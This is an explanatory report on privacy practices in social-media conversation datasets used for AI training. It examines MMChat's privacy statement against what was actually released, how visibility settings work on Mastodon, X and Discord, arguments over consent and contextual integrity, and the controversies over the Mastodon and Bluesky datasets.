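# Privacy in collecting social-media conversations for AI training: visibility settings, removal of identifiers and release of image addresses

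## The three practices and a dataset that states them together

A social-media conversation dataset is a collection of posts and replies that researchers copy from a platform such as Weibo, Reddit or X to train or test AI models. The people who wrote the posts often do not know they have been copied, so researchers who publish such a dataset tend to attach a short privacy statement, in which they commonly describe three practices. They collect only posts that users have left visible to everyone, filter out details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and publish the web addresses of pictures while leaving the pictures themselves on the platform's servers.

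A corpus is a collection of text, images or both, assembled to train or test an AI model. Scraping means collecting content from websites with an automated program, which requests pages and saves the parts its operator wants. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, notes in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that scraping often takes place without the knowledge of the people whose data it collects.

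Personal data means any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. Even a comment that anyone can read is personal data if someone can work out who wrote it. The law firm Baker McKenzie, writing about the EDPB's guidelines, found it unsurprising that the Board applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to scraping on this basis. A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a phone number, an email address or an account name, so a filter can remove every direct identifier from a corpus and still leave much personal data in it.

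The last term is controller, which in EU law means whoever decides why and how personal data are processed and is therefore responsible for that processing. For a research corpus, the controllers are most likely the people who designed the collection and the institutions that employ them. A company that later downloads the corpus to train its own model may also become a controller.

### Why researchers want real conversations

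Researchers can also get dialogue by paying people to chat about a picture, taking lines from films, or having a language model write the conversations. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *MMChat*, objected that existing picture-based datasets treat every line of a conversation as being about the picture, which is not how people talk. In one of their examples, a user posts a photo of an old paintbox and a friend asks what it is. By the fourth message, the user is recalling childhood painting lessons and the conversation is no longer about the paintbox. A model trained only on paid chat about pictures has little chance to learn how conversations change topic like this.

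Machine-written dialogue has its own problems. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared synthetic conversations between children and adults with natural ones. The synthetic speakers produced very long, grammatically tidy utterances, used a narrower range of constructions and matched each other too closely. These results are preliminary and cover only one kind of talk, but similar differences are plausible for social media, where messages are short. The average message in MMChat is about eight and a half Chinese characters long.

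More recently, researchers have also begun using such data to predict how a particular person would respond. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to simulate individual users and built a benchmark of 216,000 responses from 26,000 people. Their sources include YouTube comments, Reddit threads, Medium posts and Amazon book reviews. For five of the six datasets, a language model wrote a profile of each user's likely demographics, interests and manner of communicating, based on up to 20 of that user's earliest responses. This work depends on knowing which posts came from the same person, so a corpus without that link would be of little use for it.

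Researchers can ask people for their conversations, but they collect far fewer that way. For *Fine-grained Fragment Retrieval in Multi-modal Long-form Dialogues*, Bi, Yuan and colleagues (2026) obtained 270 long dialogues from 12 volunteers who handed over their own records from the messaging app WeChat. That was enough for a test set. For training data, they had a language model stitch together existing short dialogues. Zheng and colleagues started from 32.4 million dialogues, 120,000 times as many as the volunteers provided.

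### How the researchers built MMChat

MMChat is a corpus of Chinese conversations that begin with a picture. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, Samsung Research and Utrecht University posted a preprint in August 2021 and published the final paper at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC) in June 2022. They describe their source in the final paper only as a Chinese social-media platform, but in the preprint they name it as Weibo, where users post short texts and photos and comment on one another's posts.

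The researchers collected the data in two phases. They first picked a few mass-media accounts by hand, all run by professionals and posting daily news on a broad range of topics. Everyone who commented under the news became a candidate "seed user", and the researchers dropped those who were not active. In the second phase, they collected images and the comments under them from the seed users' own accounts, and rebuilt conversations by tracing which comment replied to which. Starting from news accounts kept spam out, because most spammers do not bother to follow the news and reply to it.

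It also means that people would have had trouble foreseeing how they entered the corpus. When someone comments on a news item, a program visits that person's account and copies the photos there, along with whatever friends wrote beneath them, even if those friends never commented on the news. The conversations are therefore about everyday life. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues print, people discuss what is on a dinner plate, a trip to a nail salon and why someone went to bed so late.

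The 32.4 million raw dialogues came with 8.41 million images. Zheng and colleagues then discarded images of very low resolution (under 500 pixels) or extreme shape (one side more than ten times the other), and dialogues containing any message longer than 200 tokens, the units into which a language model splits text. They removed abusive content with an offensive-word list and a trained classifier. The rule that removed the most kept only photos posted without accompanying text, so that the conversation could be assumed to start from the picture. The researchers say they adopted this rule because their computing resources were limited, and that the dialogues it removed were not bad ones. The filtering left 120,840 dialogues, fewer than four in every thousand, with 204,320 images.

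### The privacy statement and the release

In a privacy statement of two short paragraphs near the end of the paper, Zheng and colleagues write that they strictly respected each user's permission setting and collected only publicly visible content. They designed rules to filter out dialogues that might expose private information, "such as phone numbers or emails". They release only the image addresses, with a script for downloading the images, and do not host the images on their own server. They release the corpus under strict terms, for academic use only.

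This describes the researchers' intentions clearly enough but is harder to check, and the filter is the best example. The researchers give thresholds for resolution, image shape and message length, but for private information they give no patterns, no count of the dialogues removed and no estimate of how many phone numbers got through. The GitHub page for *MMChat*, which has the code and download links, points to scripts for downloading images and for cross-checking against another corpus, but not to any for finding phone numbers or email addresses.

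Counts for the privacy filter would have helped, because written descriptions of filters can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues also write that they kept only dialogues of more than three utterances, but their table gives an average of 2.59 utterances per dialogue, and only about 17,000 of the 120,840 dialogues have four or more. So they cannot have applied this rule to the final corpus as described. This is probably a harmless mistake in the write-up. Readers can catch it only because the paper gives the counts, whereas nobody outside the project can check the privacy filter in the same way.

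The researchers had promised more in the preprint. They said they would publish only addresses for both the dialogues and the images, so anyone wanting the text would have to fetch it from Weibo. To get access to the corpus, users would sign a Letter of Guarantee and apply to the corresponding author. Weibo users could leave the corpus by making their posts private, which would work only if the corpus held nothing but the posts' addresses.

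| | Preprint, August 2021 | Published paper, June 2022 | Files as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Addresses only | Addresses only | Addresses, with a download script |
| Text of the dialogues | Addresses only | No such limit | Full text |
| Access | Academic use, signed letter, through the author | Academic use, "strict terms" | Open download links |
| Leaving the corpus | Make the post private | Not mentioned | No procedure described |

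The published version no longer contains the promises about dialogue addresses, the letter and removal. This fits what the researchers released, which was a set of dialogue files containing the text of the comments. Anyone can download the files from Google Drive or Baidu Netdisk, or use two lines of code to load them from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets.

The researchers also released more than the 120,840 dialogues in the main version of the dataset. The GitHub page for *MMChat* lists four versions. The largest, labelled "raw", contains 4.257 million dialogues and 4.874 million images, 35 times as many dialogues as the main version. Its dialogues and messages are also longer, so it contains roughly a hundred times as much text. The researchers said in both versions of the paper that they would share this material, which they thought would be useful for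 training larger models. They describe it as raw dialogues "filtered by our rules". The description doesn't make clear whether those rules include the ones for phone numbers and emails, so the other four million dialogues may still contain people's contact details.

For a smaller version of the dataset, annotators reviewed about 100,000 dialogues and marked, among other things, unsuitable images, which the researchers defined to include selfies. Only 19,900 dialogues passed all the checks. But the download includes everything the annotators reviewed, along with their labels, so the file still contains the addresses of selfies they rejected.

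The documentation on Hugging Face is also thin. Each dataset on the site has a "card", a standard form for describing what it contains and how its makers collected it. The *Dataset Card for MMChat* includes statistics, but its section on personal and sensitive information reads "[Needs More Information]". The sections on how the data were collected, who produced the language and what biases to expect read the same, so the gap is not specific to privacy.

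The release carries three different licence wordings. The paper limits the corpus to academic use. On the card, the makers ask people to restrict it to non-commercial purposes and refer them to a Weibo policy. The licence field in the Hugging Face loading script contains only "MIT", the name of a permissive software licence that lets anyone use, copy and sell the material. A comment in the script describes the field as the licence for the dataset, though whoever filled it in may have been thinking of the code. The card's terms would allow a hobbyist to build a free chatbot, which the paper's would not, and only the script's would allow a company to build a paid one. This leaves open whether any of these terms binds someone who simply downloads the files.

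### Academic-use terms in other corpora

MMChat is not unusual in any of this. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2022) built *MMDialog*, an English counterpart with 1.08 million dialogues and 1.53 million images from a worldwide platform that they do not name. They collected the data through an interface that the platform opened to academics, starting from 4,184 popular hashtags. They deleted web addresses and @-mentions from the text, listing this as the removal of "irregular characters" among other steps to improve quality. Five days after the first version, in a revision meant partly to protect privacy, they also hashed the images' keys, turning them into strings that are hard to reverse. Otherwise, like Zheng and colleagues, they relied on a release "under strict terms for academic people only".

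Some researchers of the period were stricter about text. *Borrowing Human Senses* (2023) describes a large Twitter corpus and a plan to release only the post IDs, to people who signed a declaration that they would use the corpus for research and would not collect sensitive or personal information. The paper cites Twitter's policy on sharing datasets as the reason for this restriction. A post ID is the number a platform uses to identify a post. Anyone who has the ID must request the text from the platform, and cannot retrieve it if the author has deleted the post. The plan in the MMChat preprint, which involved image addresses and a signed letter, was similar.

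By 2026 the statements had become longer and more specific. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 1.1 million public posts from conversations with the chatbot Grok on X. They replaced names with numbered tokens and released post IDs with a tool for retrieving the text. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a dataset of real online discussions, replaces usernames with hashes made with a secret extra value, or salt, that only the lead researcher can access. People who want the data must identify themselves and state how they intend to use it, and anyone who wants their own data removed can write to a contact address. *Wiki-Talkie* acknowledges that some real names and oddly spelled usernames probably remain in the comments. Readers learn more about the filter from this admission than from anything in the MMChat statement, though it came five years later, after much argument about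 scraping.

In June 2026, Bi and colleagues still listed the older corpora MMChat and MMDialog among the main datasets of their kind.

### Four separate questions

A privacy statement of this kind makes it easy to treat several questions as one, even though a reassuring answer to one leaves the others open. These questions are who could see the post, whether the people involved agreed to this reuse of it, whom a reader of the corpus can identify, and who holds copies.

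If the researchers applied MMChat's rule about permission settings as they say, every photo was public on the day the program collected it. But only the person who posted the photo chose that setting, and other people wrote many of the words in the corpus, in comments underneath.

Zheng and colleagues mention neither consent nor notice to users in their statement, so only the permission setting could indicate that users agreed, and it is not obvious that it does. A user who lets strangers see a picture of dinner has decided who can look at it, and in 2021 few Weibo users can have had dialogue models in mind when they made that decision.

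The filter for phone numbers and email addresses is meant to prevent identification. MMChat has another protection that the statement does not mention, which is that its records hold the comments, the text of the post and the image addresses but have no field for account names. Yet the filter would find nothing to remove in one dialogue printed in the paper, where a commenter gives a home city in Fujian province, says they are studying in another part of the country, and names the channel on which they saw the person they are writing to. The image addresses may also reveal something about the accounts that posted the images.

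Publishing image addresses instead of the images affects only who holds copies of the pictures. The text of the comments is now stored on three file-hosting services and by everyone who has downloaded it. The pictures are on Weibo's servers, and anyone who runs the download script gets copies too. Zheng and colleagues must have had their own copies, since they ran object-detection software on the images and showed them to annotators, so their promise not to host the images concerns only publication. A user who deletes a photo from Weibo can prevent later downloads but can't remove the copies other people have already made.

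## What a visibility setting tells a data collector

A visibility setting is an access rule that determines who can see a post on a platform. Each time someone requests the post, the platform checks whether the setting allows that requester to see it, then either sends the post or refuses. A collector who receives a post therefore learns only that the platform let this requester have it at that moment. The platform might refuse another requester, or the same one a week later.

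The first promise in the MMChat statement, that the researchers respected each user's permission setting, depends on this rule. Its practical meaning depends on which settings the platform offers and how the researchers' program requested the posts.

### The settings on Mastodon and X

Mastodon is free software that lets anyone run a social-media server and connect it to others. Its users choose one of four visibility settings for each post. The default is public, and anyone can open a public post without logging in. Anyone can also open a "quiet public" post from its address or the author's profile, but Mastodon keeps it out of search results and live feeds. A followers post goes to the author's followers and anyone it mentions, and a private mention goes only to the people it mentions.

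On X, users make one choice for the whole account. Posts are public by default, and according to X's *About public and protected Posts*, anyone can see them, with or without an X account. If users protect their posts, only their followers can see them, and they must approve new followers. Protecting an account also hides its earlier public posts from non-followers, and unprotecting it makes every earlier protected post public. Mastodon users, by contrast, cannot make past public posts private.

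| Setting | What a program gets without logging in | What it gets through an account |
|---|---|---|
| Mastodon, public | The post | The post |
| Mastodon, quiet public | The post, but not through search | The post, but not through search |
| Mastodon, followers | "Record not found" | The post, if the account follows the author or the post mentions it |
| Mastodon, private mention | "Record not found" | The post, if it mentions the account |
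| X, public | The post, by X's description | The post |
| X, protected | No post, though a link to an image in it still works | The post, if the account follows the author |

Many platforms also run an official data interface, or API, which gives programs structured records instead of web pages. Mastodon's API follows the same visibility rules as its website. It returns "Record not found" both for a post that the requester isn't allowed to see and for one that doesn't exist. If a program requests many posts at once, the API omits any that the program isn't allowed to see. Collectors therefore can't count the posts that visibility settings kept from them.

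Some Mastodon servers require a login for every request, so a program without an account cannot read even the posts set to public.

A platform's website can also show posts that its data interface withholds. In an undated question on a programmers' forum, *Weibo error 20112 when attempting to access a user's post*, Subtlebot reported that Weibo's data interface would not return other people's posts. Weibo's documentation attributed that error to the author's privacy settings. Another developer replied that one such post still opened in a web browser. Two forum users are weak evidence, and Weibo may have changed since. But if they were right, a program reading web pages would have collected posts that the official interface withheld for privacy reasons.

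### Three ways to respect a setting

Suppose a Mastodon user posts a recipe as public, news of a job as quiet public, and news of an illness to followers only. Three researchers then collect posts from the user's profile.

One researcher's program doesn't log in. It collects the recipe and the job news, but as long as Mastodon enforces its rules correctly, it can't collect posts meant only for followers.

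Another researcher uses an account that follows this person and gets all three posts. Mastodon has still sent only what the account was allowed to see. The researcher may only need to press "follow" to get this access, because users can let Mastodon accept new followers automatically. Mastodon warns these users that anyone could then follow them to read their older posts.

The remaining researcher reads the visibility field, a label that Mastodon's interface attaches to each post, and keeps only posts labelled "public". This leaves only the recipe, because quiet public posts are labelled "unlisted".

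All three could write that they strictly respected each user's permission setting. Zheng and colleagues add that they collected only publicly visible content, but this rules out the news of the illness only if "publicly" means visible to everyone. Some researchers use the word for anything an ordinary account can reach. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether their program logged in to Weibo or read a visibility field.

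Researchers collecting conversations have a practical reason to log in. Without a login, Mastodon's interface returns at most 40 earlier posts and 60 replies from a thread. Logging in raises both limits to 4,096, but also returns any private posts the account can see. A researcher who logs in only to get complete threads will therefore collect these private posts too, unless the program checks the visibility field.

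None of these methods would detect a user's other wishes about reuse. For example, Mastodon users can opt out of search-engine indexing. This adds a "noindex" flag to their pages but leaves them public, so a program that checks only visibility will still copy them.

### Comments and photos of other people

Whichever method researchers use, the setting they check may not belong to the person whose words or face they are copying.

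Comments are the most common case in which someone other than the writer determines who can see a text. Facebook's *What is public information?*, an older help page, says that a comment on someone else's public post is also public, and warns that other people can make public what a user shared only with them. Meta's *Protect personal information* says that when a user posts on another person's profile, that person controls who can see the post.

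Other platforms give the person replying more control. On Mastodon, each reply has its own visibility setting, and when a server gathers the missing replies in a thread, it does not fetch those meant for followers. On X, only followers can see a protected user's replies. So a program that collects a public thread without logging in will miss a cautious person's replies on Mastodon or X, but may collect them in full on Facebook.

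Much of the text in MMChat is comments of this kind, and Zheng and colleagues don't say whether Weibo gave commenters their own visibility setting.

People in photos have even less control. Facebook's *Basic Privacy Settings & Tools*, a help page from 2016, says that when someone else tags a user in a post, that person controls the post's audience. The tag links the user's account to the post and can widen its audience, since Meta notes that the tagged user's friends may also see it. Someone who appears in the photo without a tag, or who has no account, has no setting that controls it. A collector can therefore obey every visibility setting and still copy the face of someone whose own account is private.

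The annotators who checked part of MMChat marked selfies as unsuitable. But a selfie usually shows the person who chose the visibility setting. The researchers describe no similar check for photos of friends, children or strangers, who did not choose it.

### Settings that nobody chose

A post labelled "public" may come from someone who thought about the audience or from someone who never opened the settings menu. How many of these people meant to post publicly depends partly on the platform's default. X and Mastodon accounts are public by default, while Meta makes the Instagram accounts of new users under 16 private.

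Facebook used to set the default audience for each new post to the one the user had chosen most recently, according to Meta's *Here's What You Need to Know About Our Updated Privacy Policy* (2022). Someone who made one post public, perhaps to find a lost cat, would also make the next ones public unless they changed the audience back. In May 2022 Facebook began letting users pick a default that stays the same until they change it.

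A platform can also change the effect of a choice a user has already made. ABC News' *You may have blocked someone on X* describes how X changed blocking so that blocked accounts can see the blocker's public posts. People who had relied on blocking to hide their public posts from someone lost that protection without changing a setting.

People can also pick the wrong audience by mistake. Even a collector who follows every setting exactly when building a corpus of public posts will include some that people made public by accident, and will miss those they accidentally made too private.

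### Discord and the group that anyone can join

Large open groups are harder to classify. Discord, which has many of them, hosts chat communities called servers, each divided into channels. A server's administrators decide which members can read each channel, and members can't set an audience for individual messages. Servers that meet certain requirements can appear in a directory called Server Discovery, and *A Party That Never Stops* (2025) explains that users can preview a listed server's public channels before joining.

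In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) used this directory to build a corpus of 2.05 billion messages from 4.74 million users. They searched the directory for every combination of up to four letters and digits, found 31,673 servers, and picked 3,167 of them at random, about a tenth. They used Discord's data interface to find the publicly accessible channels in each selected server, then requested all the messages in them.

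The collection ran from 17 December 2024 to 2 January 2025, but the messages go back to 2015. Anyone who joins a Discord server can read every undeleted message in its public channels, and programs can get the same history through the data interface.

That history makes "anyone may join" a poor guide to what the writers expected. The listed servers each had at least 1,000 members, but many must have started much smaller. Someone who wrote to thirty people in 2017 could have known most of the readers. By 2024 any stranger who joined could read the same message, even if no administrator had changed the channel's settings. The corpus also holds many messages per user, about 350 on average after excluding the 17% of messages that came from bots.

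Some of this talk is personal, with topics that include mental health and online dating, according to Aquino and colleagues. *Understanding #vent Channels on Discord* (2024) draws on 13 interviews about channels where people vent and others reply with support. The interviews don't show whether the corpus includes any such channel, and one of the servers used for recruitment had only 500 to 1,000 members, too few for the directory. But if a large listed server opened its vent channel to everyone, the program would have treated it like any other channel.

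Aquino and colleagues write that these groups are explicitly public under Discord's terms of use, although elsewhere they call Discord "semi-private". They say they used Discord's public API. Discord objected after 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* drew attention to the corpus. In Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, a Discord spokesperson says an initial investigation found that "user accounts" had accessed the servers and scraped data without permission. The spokesperson also calls the servers "discoverable and widely accessible", so the two sides agree that strangers could read the messages but disagree about whether the researchers were allowed to copy them. In a separate notice, Discord says its terms prohibit joining public servers to scrape user information and running automated user accounts.

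Both descriptions of the method can be true, since a program can use a data interface while logged in as an ordinary user. But someone who read only the researchers' description would not know that the collection involved user accounts.

Other researchers define "public" differently on the same platform. *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2025) relies on publicly available invitation links. By that test, a club of forty people would count as public if someone had posted its invitation link on a forum, though it is far too small for the directory. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) counts a channel as publicly accessible if every member of the server can see it. That is a reasonable test for the official server of VRChat, a virtual-reality platform, but on a company's internal server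 it would make the general staff chat public.

### What a dataset paper would have to report

Jones, Zahrah and Nurse (2024), in *Embedding Privacy in Computational Social Science and Artificial Intelligence Research*, warn that following a platform's terms may not be enough to protect people's privacy. They ask researchers who share a dataset to describe clearly what they did to protect the people in it. For visibility settings, a reader would need to know:

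- whether the program logged in and, if so, whom its account followed and which groups it had joined
- whether it read web pages or used a data interface, and which visibility labels it kept
- when it collected the posts, and whether the researchers checked the settings again before release
- whose setting the researchers checked for comments and for photos of other people
- how a stranger could get into any group they collected from, and how many members it had

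Aquino and colleagues give the dates, the interface, how they chose servers and the minimum server size, which is enough for outsiders to question their use of the word "public". Zheng and colleagues give no such details for MMChat's permission rule, so a reader cannot tell which of these methods they used.

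## Whether a public post is agreed to for AI training

Many researchers who collect public posts see no need to ask the authors first. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of political posts from the social network Bluesky, the researchers describe user identifiers and posts there as "inherently public". The reasoning behind that phrase usually goes like this:

1. The author chose to show the post to everyone.
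2. What everyone may read, anyone may copy.
3. Training a model on a text is a way of reading it.
4. So nobody needs further permission to train on the post.

### The case for not asking

People gain readers by posting publicly, and most could have chosen a smaller audience. After a Bluesky dataset was removed from Hugging Face in 2024, a commenter in tobiasdrundridge's *Discussion about dataset removal* argued, "If a human can read it for free, so can a machine." Another wrote that people had chosen to publish this material and that civilisation progresses by making and sharing archives. Someone else feared that if researchers stopped releasing such datasets, companies would build their own with less care.

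Open data also has scientific uses. One example in the same thread is measuring how often people write image descriptions for blind users, which requires a great many posts. In *Privacy in Public?*, Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya criticise the argument from visibility but accept that an accurate record of online speech can be a public good. They also note that US federal rules exempt publicly available data from review by university ethics boards.

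Asking every user for consent would also take a lot of work. MMChat began with 32.4 million dialogues, and spending one minute on each would take a researcher more than sixty years of nonstop work. Jones and colleagues cite guidance for internet researchers that calls the traditional ways of getting informed consent "impractical" at this scale. Two university ethics boards waived consent for *A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset of social connections on Bluesky. The paper suggests that obtaining consent from every user would have put privacy at greater risk than collecting public data did, presumably because the researchers would have had to contact everyone and keep a record of who answered.

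### Where the premises give way

Default settings and other people's settings weaken the claim that a post's author chose its audience, and even a deliberate choice may not last. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya collected tweets about the 2020 US presidential election and later tried to reopen samples from the beginning and end of their collection. Only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, another 20% came from accounts since suspended, and about 4% came from accounts that their owners had made private or deactivated. The researchers note that election tweets probably disappear more often than most. They interpret the deletions as a kind of implied opt-out.

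Someone who collects public posts gets a permanent, searchable record from which other people can infer things the posters never wrote, whereas an ordinary reader sees a few posts and forgets most of them. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite a 2013 study that used the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers to predict their political party with 85% accuracy and their sexual orientation with 88%. One objector in the Hugging Face thread asked whether people would record strangers' conversations in a public place without consent, and a defender answered that security cameras do this all the time. That is true, but few people would accept the camera's owner publishing the transcripts with names attached.

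Training resembles reading in that the model mostly retains general patterns of language. A program feeds it passages and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. But models sometimes memorise passages well enough to reproduce them, and researchers have extracted a person's name, phone number and address from the language model GPT-2. Unlike reading, training also requires somebody to assemble a corpus first, and researchers often publish that corpus.

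Some researchers look to the platform's terms of service for the missing agreement. Jones and colleagues doubt that the terms provide it, because users seldom read or understand them.

Researchers don't ask people for agreement because asking is difficult, but that difficulty doesn't show that anyone agreed. It better supports a different argument, that some research is valuable enough to go ahead without agreement. That may well be right in particular cases, and EU law allows similar reasoning under the name of legitimate interest. But researchers who rely on this argument need to show what the benefit is, what could go wrong and how people can refuse, and a post's visibility setting doesn't establish any of these.

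### A bowl of soup and the norms around it

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a public post can still be misused. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) summarise it in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* as the view that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the context. To analyse a flow, one asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle").

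Suppose Mei posts a photo of soup from a public account. Her friend Jun asks whether the soup is for Mei's father. Mei replies that he came home from hospital on Tuesday and has been hiding his heart pills in the plant pots. Jun answers that her own mother did the same.

Mei and Jun are the senders, and the information is family health news about two parents who have posted nothing themselves. The recipients are friends and anyone who scrolls past. Most users would recognise the unwritten terms, which are that people may read, laugh and reply, and that Mei can delete the post tomorrow.

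Now a researcher copies the conversation into a corpus. It is still health news about the same two parents, but the sender is someone neither woman knows, and the recipients are anyone who downloads the file. The terms are a licence that Mei has never seen, and she can't delete the copy.

The theory allows some new flows of information. A study of how families cope with medication might serve values that Mei and Jun share, while a chatbot that imitates Mei to her friends probably would not. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues for this kind of analysis, which considers roles, values and functions as well as whether somebody shared "private" information.

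The theory lacks an easy way to find out what the norm is. *Position* (2025) criticises AI researchers who treat survey answers as if they were norms, and quotes Nissenbaum's own warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". How common or popular a practice is does not show whether it is just or worthwhile. Surveys can still help test the argument from visibility, because it depends on a claim about what people meant to allow.

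### What users know and want

Loakman and Lin (2026) asked in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data, such as social-media posts, without explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favour. Among 76 people who work on AI in universities or industry, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour.

Loakman and Lin gathered the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents lived in Europe. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the 90% is not an estimate for any country. Loakman and Lin also discuss the result largely in terms of copyright, and some respondents may have cared more about payment than privacy. Still, practitioners almost certainly knew how AI companies use public data, and most of them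 opposed it too.

Meta began training on the public posts of adult European users on 27 May 2025, and according to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), users could object at any time. The privacy campaign group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. noyb was not a neutral source, since it was considering a class action against Meta. Its *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 27% of those surveyed had not heard of the plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered seeing the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

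The 7% in the title are people who want Meta to use their data for AI. The other 93% may include people who don't care as well as people who object. The awareness figures are more relevant to consent, because people who have never heard of a practice can't have agreed to it by continuing to post. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes a comment from someone who had "only just found out" about a partnership under which an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years.

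Both surveys asked about companies, and people may feel differently about a university. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated how appropriate hypothetical uses of people's ChatGPT histories were, from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the recipient, the purpose, the topic and whether the person had consented. Ratings depended heavily on who received the data and why. Consent and anonymisation raised them, but did not fully make up for a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose. Chat histories are more private than posts, so the ratings don't apply directly to posts. But if purpose matters this much, labelling a file "academic use" offers little reassurance when anyone can download it.

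People's reluctance to share their data can change. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) studied X users' willingness to give their data to university researchers and, according to its full title, found that marketplaces could increase it at low prices. Some people who object to collection without notice would apparently agree to a fair offer.

### The Mastodon dataset

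*Mastodon Content Warnings* (Zignani, Quadri and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset meant to help others build software that detects inappropriate posts. The researchers downloaded 5,877,355 posts from the public timelines of 363 Mastodon servers that allowed posts in English. For labels they used Mastodon's content warnings, lines of text behind which users can hide a post. They published the dataset in Harvard's Dataverse repository under CC0, a licence that in effect puts a work in the public domain.

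The researchers replaced user identifiers with hashes because users might not know that their posts were public and reusable. They argued that collecting public data seemed to comply with Mastodon's standard terms because the terms never explicitly mention it. They also obeyed each server's robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator tells automated programs which pages they may visit.

Forty-four administrators, scholars and users answered in *An Open Letter from the Mastodon Community* (2020). They pointed out that the corpus contained 10,487 posts from Scholar Social, a server whose rules required researchers to submit their protocol and ethics approval unless individual users had opted in. The hashing had also failed to hide usernames, because each record kept the post's web address, which contained the author's username. The signatories also objected to the licence, because the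 posts belonged to the people who wrote them, and to the failure to consider minorities who might face harassment.

They also thought the researchers had misread the posts by taking them out of the context of Mastodon's customs. Mastodon users put content warnings on posts about food out of courtesy to people with eating disorders, and also use them to hide the punchlines of jokes. "Cauliflower" and "cheesesteak" stood out in the researchers' chart of "inappropriate" vocabulary.

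One complaint in the letter is weaker. The signatories faulted the researchers for describing two visibility settings when Mastodon has four. The description was wrong, but the collection probably respected users' visibility settings, because the program read only local timelines, which the signatories themselves say hold public posts.

By the time of the letter, Harvard had already withdrawn the dataset. The signatories asked the researchers to apologise publicly, retract the paper, delete every copy of the data and disclose their funding. The researchers later agreed to the removal of the paper, which its publisher, the AI association AAAI, announced in November 2022. AAAI's *Statement of Removal* (2022) cites breaches of terms of service and of privacy law. The university's ethics committee had found violations of EU data-protection law because a figure in the paper showed a user's username,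 and it also criticised the licence. AAAI asks people not to cite the paper. In its stated reasons, AAAI doesn't say that every public post needs its author's consent, so the case doesn't settle what would have happened to a corpus with proper hashing and permission from the servers.

### A million Bluesky posts

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded one million public Bluesky posts with their times and authors. The posts came from Bluesky's "firehose", a public feed of activity across the network. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* quotes the dataset's page, which listed training language models among the uses and ruled out extracting personal information about users.

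Hundreds of people complained, and van Strien had removed the posts by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* quotes van Strien as writing, "I recognize this approach violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection."

Many of the objectors knew that strangers could read their posts. The user tobiasdrundridge wrote that the objection had nothing to do with legality or copyright, and that it was unpleasant "to be treated like a resource". Others said the collection should have been opt-in. When objectors were called naive about an open network, one replied, "Nobody is expecting privacy." This person expected researchers to respect people's wishes about training. Someone replying from the dataset's side, apparently van Strien,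 conceded that the collection had been handled the wrong way and welcomed the idea of letting people decide whether to take part.

The defenders said that removal was pointless because anyone could rebuild the dataset in hours. Other people soon uploaded sets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, some of them to taunt the objectors. The description of the largest included the advice "Then don't post." There was abuse from the objectors' side too, and Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* records death threats in response to the original dataset.

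The later uploads show that openness makes copying easy. They are poor evidence that users agreed, since the uploaders knew that many objected and went ahead anyway. 404 Media contrasts these uploads with an earlier research corpus of 235 million Bluesky posts, whose makers anonymised it and explained how users could ask to be left out.

### Ways to state a wish about reuse

If a visibility setting specifies only who may read a post, users and websites need another way to state how it may be used. Several methods exist, and they differ in whose wishes they express.

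Robots.txt reflects the wishes of the site's operator, not its users. Zignani and colleagues obeyed it and still collected from people who did not want to be studied. The same mismatch exists on Bluesky. In November 2024 the company said it had no intention of training generative AI on users' posts, but The Verge (2024) reported that its robots.txt did not exclude crawlers from Google, OpenAI or others. Crawlers can also ignore the file. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reported that EU regulators published a summary in October 2026 recommending that AI developers avoid sites that use the file to block scraping.

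Platform terms are a contract between the platform and its users. X's terms of November 2024 explicitly allow it to use posts to train its AI, but it isn't clear that they give a university any permission. Commenters on Hugging Face disagreed about whether Bluesky's terms let the company pass its own rights on to outside developers.

Terms can also forbid reuse. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) notes that some Mastodon servers prohibit data mining without consent. A collector who covers 363 servers may therefore have to read 363 sets of rules. If a platform offers an opt-out, it covers only that platform's own training and may be awkward to use. One person in *Move Fast and Mend Things* complained that before they could refuse, they had to send screenshots proving that the company's AI held their personal information.

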